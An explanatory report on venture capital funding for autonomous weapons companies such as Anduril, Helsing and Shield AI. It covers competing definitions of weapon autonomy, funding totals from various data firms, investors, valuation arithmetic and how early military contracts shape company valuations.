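# Venture funding for autonomous weapons companies, and the governance questions their rising valuations raise

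## What is an autonomous weapons company, and how does venture capital work?

An autonomous weapons company makes armed machines that can carry out some or all of an attack without a person steering them, or the software that directs such machines. Its products may include aerial drones, uncrewed boats and aircraft, gun mounts that follow a moving target, or programs that connect many of these. Many of the best-known firms are young and private, and they pay for their growth largely with venture capital, which is money that professional investors give young businesses in exchange for shares. Since 2022, private investors have put tens of billions of dollars into the field. A company's valuation is the price of the whole company implied by the price of the shares it last sold. Anduril, a Californian maker of drones and military software, had a valuation of $30.5 billion in June 2025 and about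 $90 billion in October 2026.

Supporters see venture funding for autonomous weapons as a remedy for slow military purchasing, since companies can use investors' money to build weapons before a government decides whether to buy them. Critics think it weakens restraint on the use of force, because a company with a high valuation to justify has a strong incentive to sell more weapons that need less human control over their use of force. Judging either view requires knowing what these companies sell, how their investors earn a return and how armed forces buy weapons.

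### Which weapons count as autonomous

Governments have never agreed on an international definition of autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The usual starting point is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a policy of the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War). Known as Directive 3000.09, it revised a 2012 policy. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to use force against it. As Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, the revision dropped the word "human" from the 2012 phrase "human operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the substance stayed the same.

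Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is. This is easiest to see by looking at whether a person or the machine picks the target.

After a pilot marks a truck on a screen, some drones can steer themselves through the last stretch of the flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. These drones are semi-autonomous weapons. Such a weapon may track the target, time the shot and home in, as long as a person chooses the target. Soldiers and officials call this arrangement "human in the loop". Many "fire and forget" missiles are also semi-autonomous.

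On a warship, by contrast, an operator switches on the close-in missile defence, which then detects incoming missiles and fires at them by itself, since a missile may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The operator watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and the arrangement is commonly called "human on the loop".

Some loitering munitions, which are drones that carry a warhead and circle over an area, can attack without even a human supervisor. They can search for enemy radars and dive on any that match a stored signal. A commander chooses the area and the kind of target, but nobody chooses the particular radar. This is full autonomy, or "human out of the loop".

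Under the directive's glossary, a weapon still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator picks a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A particular model of tank does not qualify. If a commander sends ten drones against the tanks that a scout has just seen at a crossroads, the attack is semi-autonomous. If the commander sends the same drones to hunt for any tank of that model in the valley, it is autonomous.

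The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way but focuses on what triggers the strike. In the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an autonomous weapon selects and applies force to targets "without human intervention". After a person activates it, it strikes when its sensor readings match a general "target profile", such as the shape, heat or radar signature of a type of vehicle. A later ICRC (2026) position paper adds that the user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. A weapon that only steers itself, or only locks on to a specific target that someone has already defined, does not qualify.

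The two definitions differ on mines. The ICRC counts them as crude autonomous weapons because a footstep or a passing hull sets them off, while the Pentagon excludes them from its directive. Both definitions cover far more than new technology. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), an article on the law of war, notes that the prevailing wording includes mundane equipment that has existed for decades, and the ICRC agrees that an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence.

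According to the ICRC, the older systems have been tolerable because of how armed forces use them. Operators supervise almost all of them in real time, and many are fixed in place. They generally fire only at military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where no civilians are present. The ICRC worries that current military investment is expanding the use of autonomous weapons to more kinds of targets and more places.

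### What the companies sell

Autonomous weapons companies mostly sell vehicles that can carry a warhead or a gun, along with software to help operate them. The customer decides how much of the work to hand over to the software. Few of these companies would describe their product as a "killer robot", the campaigners' phrase for a fully autonomous weapon.

Customers have practical reasons to want that share to grow. Most drones depend on a constant radio link to a pilot, which jamming, hills or distance can cut. They also take a lot of labor. *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the crew for one strike by a small camera-guided drone in Ukraine at three to six. Software that can finish an attack after the link drops, or let one person run several drones, is worth paying for even if a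 human still picks every target.

Sellers also have reasons to keep a product from being classified as an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, a weapon with no autonomous mode does not need the extra review by senior officials that many autonomous weapons must pass, and the directive does not cover unarmed drones. A company can therefore develop most of the same technology, including flight, navigation and target recognition, on a product that nobody would classify as an autonomous weapon.

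A product description may not show whether a weapon is autonomous. Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026, detects and tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) presents it as an example of autonomous weapons that already exist. But a semi-autonomous weapon may also detect, track and aim. Bullfrog is semi-autonomous if a marine chooses which drone to shoot, and autonomous if the marine only switches it on. The Pentagon's rules expressly allow for weapons that have both modes.

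Software is even harder to classify. Anduril's Lattice directs the company's drones, and other manufacturers offer similar programs. Bondar and Mande argue that once such software can combine sensor feeds, pick targets and order strikes on its own, it meets the Pentagon's test, and that officials should treat it as a weapon in its own right instead of looking only at the munition. The ICRC, however, excludes computer tools that help people decide. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the ICRC means software that leaves the decision to a person, and Bondar and Mande expect people to stop making that decision soon.

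Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 telling the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The Pentagon had 90 days, but no revised text seems to have come out by early December. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing terms over replacing them. If Bondar and Mande's wider reading prevailed, a company that has never built a drone could be classed as selling autonomous weapons.

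Whether autonomous weapons are already in use depends on the definition of autonomy. The two CSIS analysts write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy, but later write that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. These statements are consistent only because "end-to-end" autonomy requires more than the Pentagon's definition does. The analysts describe an end-to-end system as one that receives a goal, plans its own route, navigates without satellite signals, finds the target and chooses how to strike it. A drone that can't do all of this could still meet the Pentagon's definition by selecting and engaging a target unaided.

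Other weapons start-ups make products that are not autonomous in any useful sense. Some make missiles, which are usually semi-autonomous at most. Some make artillery shells, and the Pentagon's directive does not apply to unguided munitions. Others build factories or parts. Totals for "defence technology" funding often include all of these companies, so a record year for defence start-ups is weak evidence about autonomous weapons unless the figures are separated. That may not be possible within a single company, because investors buy shares in the whole company and do not price its autonomous products separately.

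### How a venture fund makes money

A venture capital firm first raises a fund from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families. Each investor promises a fixed sum, and the firm's partners decide how to invest it. The partners typically charge a yearly fee of around 2% and keep about a fifth of any profit.

With this money they buy shares in private companies, in stages called rounds. A "seed" round may go to a few engineers with a plan. Larger rounds, called Series A, Series B and so on, follow as the company has more to show. Unlike a loan, the investment has no repayment date. Investors get money back only if the company pays out profits, which young companies rarely do, or if somebody buys their shares.

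Every round puts a price on the company. The arithmetic is short:

stake = money invested ÷ valuation

Investors who put $5 billion into a company at a valuation of $61 billion get about 8% of it (5 ÷ 61). The $61 billion includes their cash, so they valued the company at $56 billion before the investment. Earlier shareholders keep all their shares but own a smaller part of the total. Someone who held 10% before the round holds about 9.2% after it, still worth $5.6 billion. Founders accept this dilution as long as each round prices the company higher than the last.

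In this example, the buyers paid for roughly one share in twelve, and the $61 billion valuation assumes that all the others would sell for the same price. Often they would sell for less. New investors commonly get the right to take their money back before ordinary shareholders if the company later sells for little, which makes their shares worth more than an employee's.

Most start-ups disappoint, and venture investors plan for that. Suppose a fund of $100 million puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and hopes to return three times its money. Twelve go bust, and seven return only what the fund put in, $35 million in total. To reach $300 million, the fund needs $265 million from the last company. If later rounds have cut the fund's stake to 8%, that company must be worth about $3.3 billion. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical. A drone maker with dependable sales of $20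 million a year to one navy might be a fine business, but it would add almost nothing to this fund's returns. The fund needs companies that could become enormous, which in weapons means companies that could win very large government orders.

They also need it to happen before the fund ends, usually after about ten years, perhaps with a short extension. By then, the partners must turn their shares into cash. They can sell the company to a bigger one, list it on a stock exchange, or find another private buyer for their stake.

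### How armed forces buy, and the valley of death

Military purchasing follows a different timetable. Normally, an armed force first writes a requirement, which states what the new equipment must do, such as how far it must fly and with what load. Companies then submit competing proposals, and one or more winners build prototypes, which the military tests. If a prototype does well and the service still wants it, officials seek to make it a programme of record, a purchase with its own line in the defence budget.

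The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control programme is in the middle of this path. The Army launched it in July 2025, then gave prototype contracts to Anduril and to Lockheed Martin, one of the large established arms companies known as prime contractors. The Maven Smart System, which is software for intelligence and targeting, reached the end of the path in March 2026, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg made it a programme of record. Parts of the armed forces were already using it by then. Programme-of-record status is the closest a weapons supplier gets to steady revenue, but it doesn't guarantee funding, because Congress votes the money year by year.

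People in the industry call the gap between a working prototype and a production order the "valley of death". In the United States, the gap exists partly because research money pays for prototypes while production generally needs procurement money, and officials start planning a year's budget roughly two years before they can spend it. A company therefore waits some time for orders after a successful trial.

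A large contractor can wait for an order because its other programmes bring in revenue. A start-up with 100 staff at $250,000 each spends $25 million a year on people alone. A $5 million prototype contract covers about ten weeks of that, and two years of waiting cost $50 million. Without outside money, the company shuts down, sells itself or looks for civilian customers. Venture capital funds the wait, and investors are betting that an order will follow. They and the companies therefore naturally press for faster routes to an order, such as other transaction agreements, a US contract form exempt from most ordinary procurement rules.

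It is harder to say how much of the wait can safely be removed. Some of it is paperwork and some is testing, and the Pentagon's directive calls for rigorous, realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons whichever buying route a programme takes.

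## How much money has gone in, and who supplies it?

Investors put $9.6 billion into defence start-ups in 2025 according to Crunchbase, $17.9 billion according to CB Insights and $49.1 billion according to PitchBook. Private companies rarely publish full accounts, so these data firms estimate totals from announcements, filings and investors' reports, and each decides which companies count as defence start-ups. All three totals were records, and Crunchbase and PitchBook have already counted more money in part of 2026 than in all of 2025.

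### Why the totals disagree

Crunchbase has the narrowest category, start-ups that serve the armed forces, national security agencies and law enforcement. Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) reports Crunchbase's yearly totals: $1.6 billion in 2020, $3.9 billion in 2021, between $2.8 billion and $3.8 billion in each of the next three years, and $9.6 billion in 2025. Start-ups in the category raised more than $14.6 billion in the first five months of 2026. Even by this narrow count, investors have put in more than $32 billion since the start of 2022. The article's headline attributes the whole $14.6 billion to "autonomous weapons startups", but the category would also include a company that sells software to the police.

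CFi.CN's *Anduril拟以千亿估值融资 国防科技受追捧* (2026), a Chinese digest of foreign press reports, gives a lower figure for a longer period. It puts the first half of 2026 at more than $12 billion, which it calls far more than all of 2025, but does not attribute the number to a data firm. The PitchBook and CB Insights totals for 2025 were both above $12 billion, so its figure cannot be on the same basis as theirs. It probably comes from a narrow count like Crunchbase's, with an earlier cut-off or a stricter definition.

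Ruitenberg (2026), in *Defense tech startups had their best funding year ever in 2025*, reports that CB Insights' funding total rose from $7.3 billion in 2024 to $17.9 billion in 2025, while PitchBook's rose from $27.2 billion to $49.1 billion. Both totals include "dual-use" companies, which sell to civilian as well as military customers. PitchBook's is so large partly because it includes companies whose main market is civilian, as long as their technology has defence uses.

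*Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) reports that PitchBook counted $54.8 billion of defense technology funding in the year to June 2025, but that total covers much more than weapons. Computing and software took $16.5 billion, autonomous systems $10.5 billion, renewable energy $4.6 billion and biotechnology $1.8 billion. The segment PitchBook calls "defense-specific", which covers missiles, munitions and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, drew under $0.6 billion, about 1%. The autonomous systems segment also includes factory automation. Makers of uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats together raised $2.3 billion in 2024, about 6% of the total PitchBook then recorded for that year.

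PitchBook also revises its past figures. In August 2025 its total for 2024 was $37.9 billion, but by January 2026 it had cut this to $27.2 billion. It has revised other figures upward. In August 2025 its total for the first quarter of that year was $9.3 billion, but in July 2026 Garfinkle (2026), in *Defense tech could be entering its awkward teenage years*, cited a PitchBook figure of about $17 billion. The older series had $50.9 billion for 2021, which is more than the "record" of 2025. Late-reported deals and changed definitions are both likely causes. A trend drawn from PitchBook reports of different dates may therefore be partly an artefact of revisions, and only figures that the firm released together can be compared safely.

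With that caution, PitchBook's total for defense tech venture capital in the third quarter of 2026 was $37.9 billion (Garfinkle, 2026, *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*), by coincidence the same as the old figure for the whole of 2024. This was 117.5% more than in the second quarter, which implies a second-quarter total of about $17.4 billion. Adding the first quarter's $19.8 billion gives roughly $75 billion in nine months.

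The accounting firm KPMG put total venture investment worldwide at $170.9 billion in that third quarter, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). On those numbers, more than a fifth of the world's venture money went into defence technology. Weapons alone can hardly account for that. The German drone and software company Helsing raised $1.8 billion in July, one of the year's biggest rounds for a weapons maker, and that is under 5% of PitchBook's defence technology total for the quarter. KPMG found that a few huge artificial intelligence deals dominated the quarter, and PitchBook probably also counts some of those companies in its computing segment.

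Different definitions can change a total this much even within one data firm. Dealroom, which tracks European start-ups, counted $2.6 billion for European defence start-ups in 2025, close to CB Insights' $2.48 billion. Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026) gives $8.7 billion for the same year. Its broader category includes quantum computers, energy storage and a $600 million round for a London company that uses AI to discover drugs. The NATO Innovation Fund invests in this wider field, so it has some interest in defining it broadly.

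The most useful minimum estimate of funding for autonomous weapons comes from adding up individual rounds. Anduril, Helsing and the American drone company Shield AI raised a total of $8.3 billion in new money from March to July 2026. This total excludes smaller companies, but it also funds the three firms' other products.

### How far a few companies dominate

Anduril's $5 billion round in May 2026 was about a third of the $14.6 billion that Crunchbase counted for the first five months of the year. Together with Shield AI's $1.5 billion in March, it made up some 45% of the total. The growth did not come from Anduril alone, since other companies raised $9.6 billion in those five months, compared with about $7.1 billion in all of 2025, when Anduril raised $2.5 billion. However, much of that $9.6 billion also went to a handful of companies.

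PitchBook counted 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026 and 269 in the third, while the money invested nearly doubled, so almost all the growth came from larger deals.

Funding is even more concentrated in Europe. Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026) reported that Dealroom had counted $7.4 billion for European defence start-ups by 20 September 2026, or 11.1% of the continent's venture money. Seven rounds brought in more than 85% of that, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026). The article describes each round as worth $1 billion or more, but that does not fit the 85% figure, which implies a total of about $6.3 billion and an average of about $900 million.

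Anduril's latest valuation, $90 billion, comes from a tender offer, an organised sale of existing shares. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reported in October that employees could sell $1.3 billion of their shares. The company receives no new cash from the sale, so it adds nothing to the money going into weapons. Helsing, by contrast, sold new shares in its July round, raising $1.8 billion at an $18 billion valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *Defense technology startup Helsing raises $1.8B at $18B valuation*).

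For several smaller European companies, the trade publication Resilience Media is the most current source. *Ukraine 2025 defence tech investment topped $57.2M* (Smith, 2026), by one of its reporters, also reports PitchBook's figures on Ukraine. The table gives the latest confirmed deal for each of the main companies.

| Company | Main products | Latest confirmed financing | Valuation (and the one before) | Source |
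|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril (US) | Drones, Lattice software | $1.3 billion tender offer, October 2026 | $90 billion ($61 billion, May 2026) | Dina |
| Shield AI (US) | Drones, Hivemind flight software | $1.5 billion, March 2026 | $12.7 billion | Garfinkle; CFi.CN |
| Saronic (US) | Uncrewed boats | Round in the first five months of 2026 | $9.25 billion ($4 billion, February 2025) | Garfinkle; Ruitenberg |
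| Mach Industries (US) | Low-cost expendable weapons | June 2026 | $1.8 billion (about half that) | CFi.CN |
| Helsing (Germany) | HX-2 drone, CA-1 Europa uncrewed jet, Centaur software | $1.8 billion, July 2026 | $18 billion | Deutscher |
| Tekever (Portugal) | Surveillance drones | $580 million, extended in November 2026 | — | Resilience Media |
| Quantum Systems (Germany) | Reconnaissance drones | €340 million in two rounds, May and November 2025 | — | Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund |
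| Kraken (UK) | Uncrewed boats | $175 million, by November 2026 | At least $1 billion | Resilience Media |
| Stark (Germany) | Strike drones | Under $100 million, 2025 | — | Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund |

These companies differ in how close their work is to autonomous weapons. Quantum Systems and Tekever mainly sell surveillance drones. Anduril makes radars and headsets alongside its armed drones, and its seabed sensors have civilian uses too.

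### Who the investors are

Funds that specialise in defence are too small to have paid for the boom. Javaheri and Waldock (2026), in *Who’s Funding Defense Tech?*, found 140 American funds with a defence focus or a record of dual-use investing, which together raised about $25.8 billion from 2019 to 2025. If they had spent it all in 2025, they would have covered roughly half of the $49.1 billion that PitchBook counted that year. Their fundraising peaked at $7.1 billion in 2023, fell to $1.5 billion in 2024 and recovered to $3.3 billion in 2025. Nine funds finished raising money in 2025, and the two largest took about 85% of the total.

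Much of the rest comes from large general venture firms. Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz, which also back consumer and business software, co-led Anduril's $5 billion round, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anduril doubles valuation to $61B in new $5B funding round* (2026). Peter Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, is another important backer, and Anduril's co-founder Trae Stephens is a partner there. Javaheri and Waldock group Thiel's circle with Andreessen Horowitz and Lux Capital in a cluster of only 11 investor families that probably supplies more money than any other.

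The number of investors has grown too. Bain's *Defense Investment at a Turning Point* counted fewer than 100 firms making venture investments in aerospace and defence in 2017 and more than 300 in 2024, many of them generalists. *Boots off the ground*, from the law firm White & Case, cites a further 41% rise in active venture firms in 2025. Mina Faltas, who runs the investment firm Washington Harbour Partners, told Garfinkle that people without expertise in defence, space or energy were now investing in those fields.

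Banks both buy shares in these companies and lend to them. JPMorganChase bought shares in Helsing's July round alongside General Catalyst, Lightspeed and Iconiq. Quantum Systems secured a €150 million debt package from the European Investment Bank and commercial banks in spring 2026, InforCapital reported. Loans mainly suit companies that already have orders. Debt to European start-ups in the wider defence, security and resilience category reached $1.4 billion in 2025, 26 times the level five years earlier, though venture capital still made up more than 80% of their funding.

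Industrial companies also invest. Axon, best known for the Taser, invested $1.2 billion in the drone maker Skydio in November 2026, after the two companies rejected an outright acquisition. Private equity firms mostly invest further down the supply chain, buying established makers of missile parts and electronics. PitchBook's *The Iran War Viewed Through a PE Lens* (2026) puts the value of private equity defence deals at $7.5 billion in 2025.

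Pension and sovereign wealth money is harder to trace because most of it comes through venture funds, which seldom name their investors. Some pension and sovereign wealth funds refuse to finance any weapons, which limits what the venture funds that invest for them can do with that money.

Public bodies supply less cash than private investors, but they can make private investors more willing to invest. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor with roots in the CIA, has backed nearly 480 companies. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital has authority to lend $984 million. It also supports a programme that helps private funds invest in critical technologies, and the participating funds expect to invest more than $4 billion. Javaheri and Waldock treat such programmes as part of the financing itself, because officials choose which technologies to test and sometimes invest alongside private funds.

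In Europe, 24 NATO allies back the NATO Innovation Fund, which has more than €1 billion to invest in start-ups and other venture funds. The European Investment Fund, part of the European Investment Bank Group, also puts public money into venture funds, which choose most of the companies. Denmark's export and investment fund, EIFO, joined Tekever's funding round in November 2026.

American investors also supplied 47% of European defence funding in 2026, according to Dealroom. PitchBook's *Defense Tech* page gives a June figure of 98% for the share of deal value involving foreign investors. The two figures are compatible because PitchBook counts the whole of a round if one foreign investor takes part, however small its share. Few large European rounds now go ahead without foreign investors, even where Europeans supply about half the money.

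### What changed after 2022

Funding did not surge immediately after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Crunchbase's total stayed below its 2021 level until 2025. PitchBook's broad count fell from $50.9 billion in 2021 to $34.1 billion in 2022 and $28.1 billion in 2023, as venture investing in general slumped. Investment in autonomous systems recovered sooner, rising from $3.7 billion in 2023 to $5.3 billion in 2024, and reached $6.7 billion in the first half of 2025.

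The war in Ukraine seems to have changed what investors thought would sell, and the money followed once they could see a way to earn a return. Jason Saltzman of CB Insights told Ruitenberg that the war had shown drones and autonomous systems working in real combat. Investors later had more chances to cash out, as PitchBook counted 40 defence technology exits (company sales and stock-market listings) worth $2.3 billion in 2023 and 71 worth $18.2 billion in 2024. Karman, a supplier of space and missile parts, listed at $22 a share in February 2025 and traded at around $51 that summer. Anduril, a private company, was valued at $14 billion in summer 2024 (Fortune, 2025), and its valuation more than doubled within a year.

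Higher budgets are a plausible cause of the growth in funding, but investors seem to have responded more to expected budgets than to current spending. According to White & Case, American military spending fell by 7.5% in 2025, to about $954 billion, the same year that PitchBook's total rose by more than 80%. Congress then approved more than $1 trillion for 2026. In Europe, Deloitte noted, defence ministers approved a €150 billion arms fund in May 2025, based partly on joint borrowing. European start-up funding rose only 38% that year by CB Insights' count, and the larger jump came in 2026. This timing fits the idea that investors waited for governments to commit, but does not prove it.

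The American war with Iran in 2026 came too late to explain the record funding of 2025, but it may help explain the investment that followed. PitchBook's analysts wrote in June that the war had sharpened interest in how fast factories can make high-speed weapons. In August they warned that investors were financing new weapons before suppliers had shown they could produce the parts at scale. Individual companies could also cite their products' use in the war. For example, a Saronic boat helped rescue the crew of an American Apache helicopter that came down near the Strait of Hormuz.

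Part of the rise in defence funding has little to do with war. Equity funding for start-ups of all kinds grew 47% in 2025, to $469.3 billion by CB Insights' count, so defence funding, which grew about 145%, would probably have risen somewhat anyway. Faltas adds that AI has made investors doubtful about ordinary business software, and that they have moved money into robotics, space, energy and defence instead. If he is right, some of this capital could leave for reasons unrelated to how well the weapons work.

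### Where funding works differently

Ukraine has some of the world's most experienced drone makers but very little venture capital. PitchBook counted $57.2 million across 28 disclosed deals there in 2025, up from $37.9 million in 2024 and $0.2 million in 2023. Kabachynskyi reported in *Ukraine's Defense Tech Boom* that the Ukrainian fund AVentures put the 2025 total at $129 million. AVentures also counts companies elsewhere with Ukrainian founders, and neither total includes undisclosed deals.

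Purchases supply far more money than venture capital. The Kyiv School of Economics valued the weapons bought from the sector in 2025 at $6.8 billion, about 120 times PitchBook's venture figure. Drones accounted for $6.3 billion. The money comes from the state budget, foreign donors and individual military units. About 88% of Ukrainian defence technology companies sell directly to units, and 64% fulfil conventional government contracts, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine built the defense industry of the future while fighting for survival*. Soldiers earn points by uploading evidence of their combat results, and can spend them on drones, robots and jamming equipment in a state-run online market.

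A Ukrainian company with a useful drone can therefore reach a customer without waiting years for a programme of record, and needs less outside money to survive. Growth is harder, because the industry's production capacity in 2025 was about $35 billion, some five times what buyers could pay for, and the points system does not extend to foreign governments, which tend to sign large multi-year contracts. Smith reports that companies that incorporate abroad to reach investors and export customers may also move their patents and tax payments out of Ukraine.

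China barely shows up in these totals. CB Insights' American and European figures for 2025 leave about $1.2 billion for the rest of the world, and Bain excludes Chinese companies from its count. The totals are weak evidence of what China spends, because state-owned groups dominate its arms industry and venture databases do not record their budgets. China's position is easier to see in components. Chinese suppliers provided 97% of Ukraine's drone imports in 2022. By 2025 the share was between 38% and 89%, depending on whether one counts whole drones or parts, and value or volume. PitchBook expects mass production of drones without Chinese parts to be years away, and the United States and other NATO countries increasingly restrict those parts in the equipment they buy.

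## Why are valuations so high, and why do they reward early contracts?

Anduril's $90 billion valuation in October was about 41 times its yearly revenue. The company took in $2.2 billion in 2025, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026). The ratio of valuation to yearly revenue, called the price-to-sales multiple, is a rough guide to how much growth investors expect. Anduril's multiple was already about 28 in May 2026, when investors valued it at $61 billion. Lockheed Martin, which sells more than $70 billion of equipment and services a year, was worth about $130 billion in July, less than twice its revenue.

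The comparison is a little unfair to Anduril, because its sales are growing fast and the 2025 figure was already out of date by October. If Anduril doubled its revenue in 2026, to $4.4 billion, a $90 billion valuation would be about 20 times that revenue. That is still more than ten times Lockheed's multiple, so most of the valuation is for sales that Anduril has not yet made.

### How much Anduril would have to sell

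Suppose an investor buys shares at the $61 billion valuation and wants to earn 25% a year for five years, a plausible target for a risky company whose shares are hard to sell. By 2031 the company must be worth:

$61 billion × 1.25⁵ ≈ $186 billion

That is before dilution. If Anduril sells new shares along the way and the investor's stake shrinks by a fifth, the company must be worth about $233 billion for the investor to earn the same return.

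The revenue Anduril would need to justify a $186 billion valuation depends on the multiple of revenue that buyers will pay in 2031. At twice revenue, slightly above Lockheed's multiple, it would need yearly sales of $93 billion, more than Lockheed's. At ten times revenue, an assumed figure for a successful and fast-growing software company, it would need $18.6 billion. The table shows the same calculation for someone who bought at the October price. The growth rates cover 2025 to 2030 because buyers in 2031 would look at the previous year's sales.

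| | Bought at $61 billion | Bought at $90 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value needed after five years | $186 billion | $275 billion |
| Yearly revenue needed at 2 times sales | $93 billion | $137 billion |
| Growth needed to get there | 111% a year | 129% a year |
| Yearly revenue needed at 10 times sales | $18.6 billion | $27.5 billion |
| Growth needed to get there | 53% a year | 66% a year |

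A more patient investor who bought in May and would accept a return of 15% a year needs the company to be worth about $123 billion. At the software multiple, that would require revenue of $12.3 billion, between five and six times the 2025 figure.

The choice of multiple affects a valuation far more than the investor's patience does. Software companies get high multiples because an extra copy costs almost nothing to make, so most of the price of each sale is profit. Each extra drone, however, needs a motor, a battery and hours of factory labour. Anduril sells both software and drones, and as a private company it does not have to publish how much it earns from each.

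The $90 billion figure is also based on a small sale. The October tender offer covered at most about 1.4% of the company, at $94.80 a share, according to Dina. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, told CNBC that such sales give staff cash without the distraction of a moving share price. But outsiders also use a moving share price to test a valuation. On a stock exchange, investors who think a company is overpriced can sell its shares or bet against them every day, and almost nobody can do that with Anduril.

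### Why investors like the product model

Much of the hope for high profits comes from the way Anduril sells weapons. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government pays a company's costs of developing a weapon, plus a fee. Suppose the expected cost is $100 million and the fee is $8 million. If the work costs $150 million instead, the government pays $158 million and the company still earns its $8 million. The company takes little risk, but it gains nothing by finding a cheaper way to do the work, and it earns no more from a great success than from a mediocre one.

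Under the product model, a company develops a weapon with its investors' money and then sells it at a set price, as a carmaker does. *Anduril explained*, from the anonymous newsletter StartupWiki (2026), describes Anduril as building first and taking all the risk itself, then letting the military choose whether to buy. Suppose a company spends $100 million developing a drone that costs $60,000 to build and sells for $100,000. It recovers its development money after selling 2,500 drones. It makes $900 million if the government buys 25,000, but loses $80 million if the government buys 500. The gamble suits venture funds, but the result depends almost entirely on whether a large order arrives.

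In practice, Anduril does not take all the risk itself, because taxpayers still pay for some of the development. In July 2025 the Army agreed to pay Anduril's team $99.6 million to build a prototype of the Next Generation Command and Control system, according to McMiler (2026), in *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*. In June 2026 the Air Force gave Anduril and its rival General Atomics contracts for drone "wingmen" that fly alongside crewed fighter jets. Those contracts cover engineering development as well as production, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

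The older companies also accept fixed prices. Boeing agreed to develop the KC-46 refuelling aircraft under a contract worth between $4.4 billion and $4.9 billion that limited what the government would pay. Technical problems then cost Boeing more than $7 billion, according to *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026). A company normally accepts a firm fixed price only when it understands the requirements and costs well, and with a new weapon it often doesn't. Every order under Anduril's largest Army contract will have a firm fixed price. Matthew Steckman, Anduril's president, told Mathews that the goal was to move risk from the government to industry. Boeing survived its losses, but they were more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue.

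### How a contract raises the price

A small contract can add far more to a company's valuation than it pays. Suppose a drone maker would be worth $10 billion if the Pentagon made its drone a programme of record, and $500 million otherwise. If investors put the chance of programme-of-record status at 10%, they value the company at $1.45 billion (10% of $10 billion plus 90% of $500 million). The Army then picks it as one of two firms to build prototypes, under a $20 million contract. If investors now put the chance at 30%, they value the company at $3.35 billion, an increase of $1.9 billion.

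Investors change their estimate so sharply because one buyer dominates the market. An American weapons company that the Pentagon turns down has few other large customers, and it generally needs the government's permission to export. Steven Simoni, who co-founded Allen Control Systems, the maker of the Bullfrog gun mount, called Anduril's Army contract a "meaningful signal". PitchBook's Ali Javaheri told Mathews the contract suggested that the government increasingly saw Anduril's technology as something it could buy repeatedly and at scale, rather than as custom research.

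A contract also makes it easier to raise the next round, which funds the company until full production. Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the Pentagon's counter-drone task force, made this argument when his task force and the Army announced ten contracts in September 2026. He said a large contract would let companies raise capital to build up their stock, because they would have "a reasonable expectation that we're going to continue to partner with them" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards*). This was a prediction, but it shows that some officials count on private investors to finance production ahead of the government's own orders.

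Some of the new money goes into factories. Castelion, founded in 2022 by three former SpaceX executives, makes a hypersonic missile called Blackbeard and is not an autonomy company, but its finances work in much the same way. The venture firm Lightspeed led an early round before a complete missile had flown. *Castelion raises $1bn at $13bn to scale hypersonic weapon production* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company has put more than $250 million of its own capital into a 1,000-acre site in New Mexico. A company that already has a factory can promise earlier delivery than a rival that must build one, which improves its chances of winning the next contract.

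Finally, a company that wins early can become hard to replace. For nearly a year, Anduril and Lockheed built competing versions of the Army's new command system. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the Army chose Anduril in June 2026 to lead work on its common data layer, the software that units' sensors, applications and weapons use to share information. The Army plans to bring the system to all 11 of its divisions within five years. By then, thousands of soldiers will have trained on it, and other suppliers will have connected their products to Anduril's Lattice software.

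Anduril argues that no company should control the whole system and that its open design lets the Army add other firms' products. That makes the connected products easier to replace, but it does much less to help the Army replace the data layer. Brent Ingraham, who leads the Army's purchasing, said of the counter-drone contracts that the service did not want to be "locked into a single vendor". For the drone wingmen, the Air Force has given separate software contracts to six companies and plans to choose a main provider by summer 2027 (Smith, 2026, *GA-ASI, Anduril Win Air Force CCA Production Contracts*). It can still compare them until then, but the winner will have much the same advantage as Anduril has in the Army.

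These steps reinforce one another, so a small early lead can grow into a large one, and an early setback can grow in the same way. Lockheed lost a small part of its business when it lost the command system contest, but a start-up with one main product might have been unable to raise another round after the same defeat.
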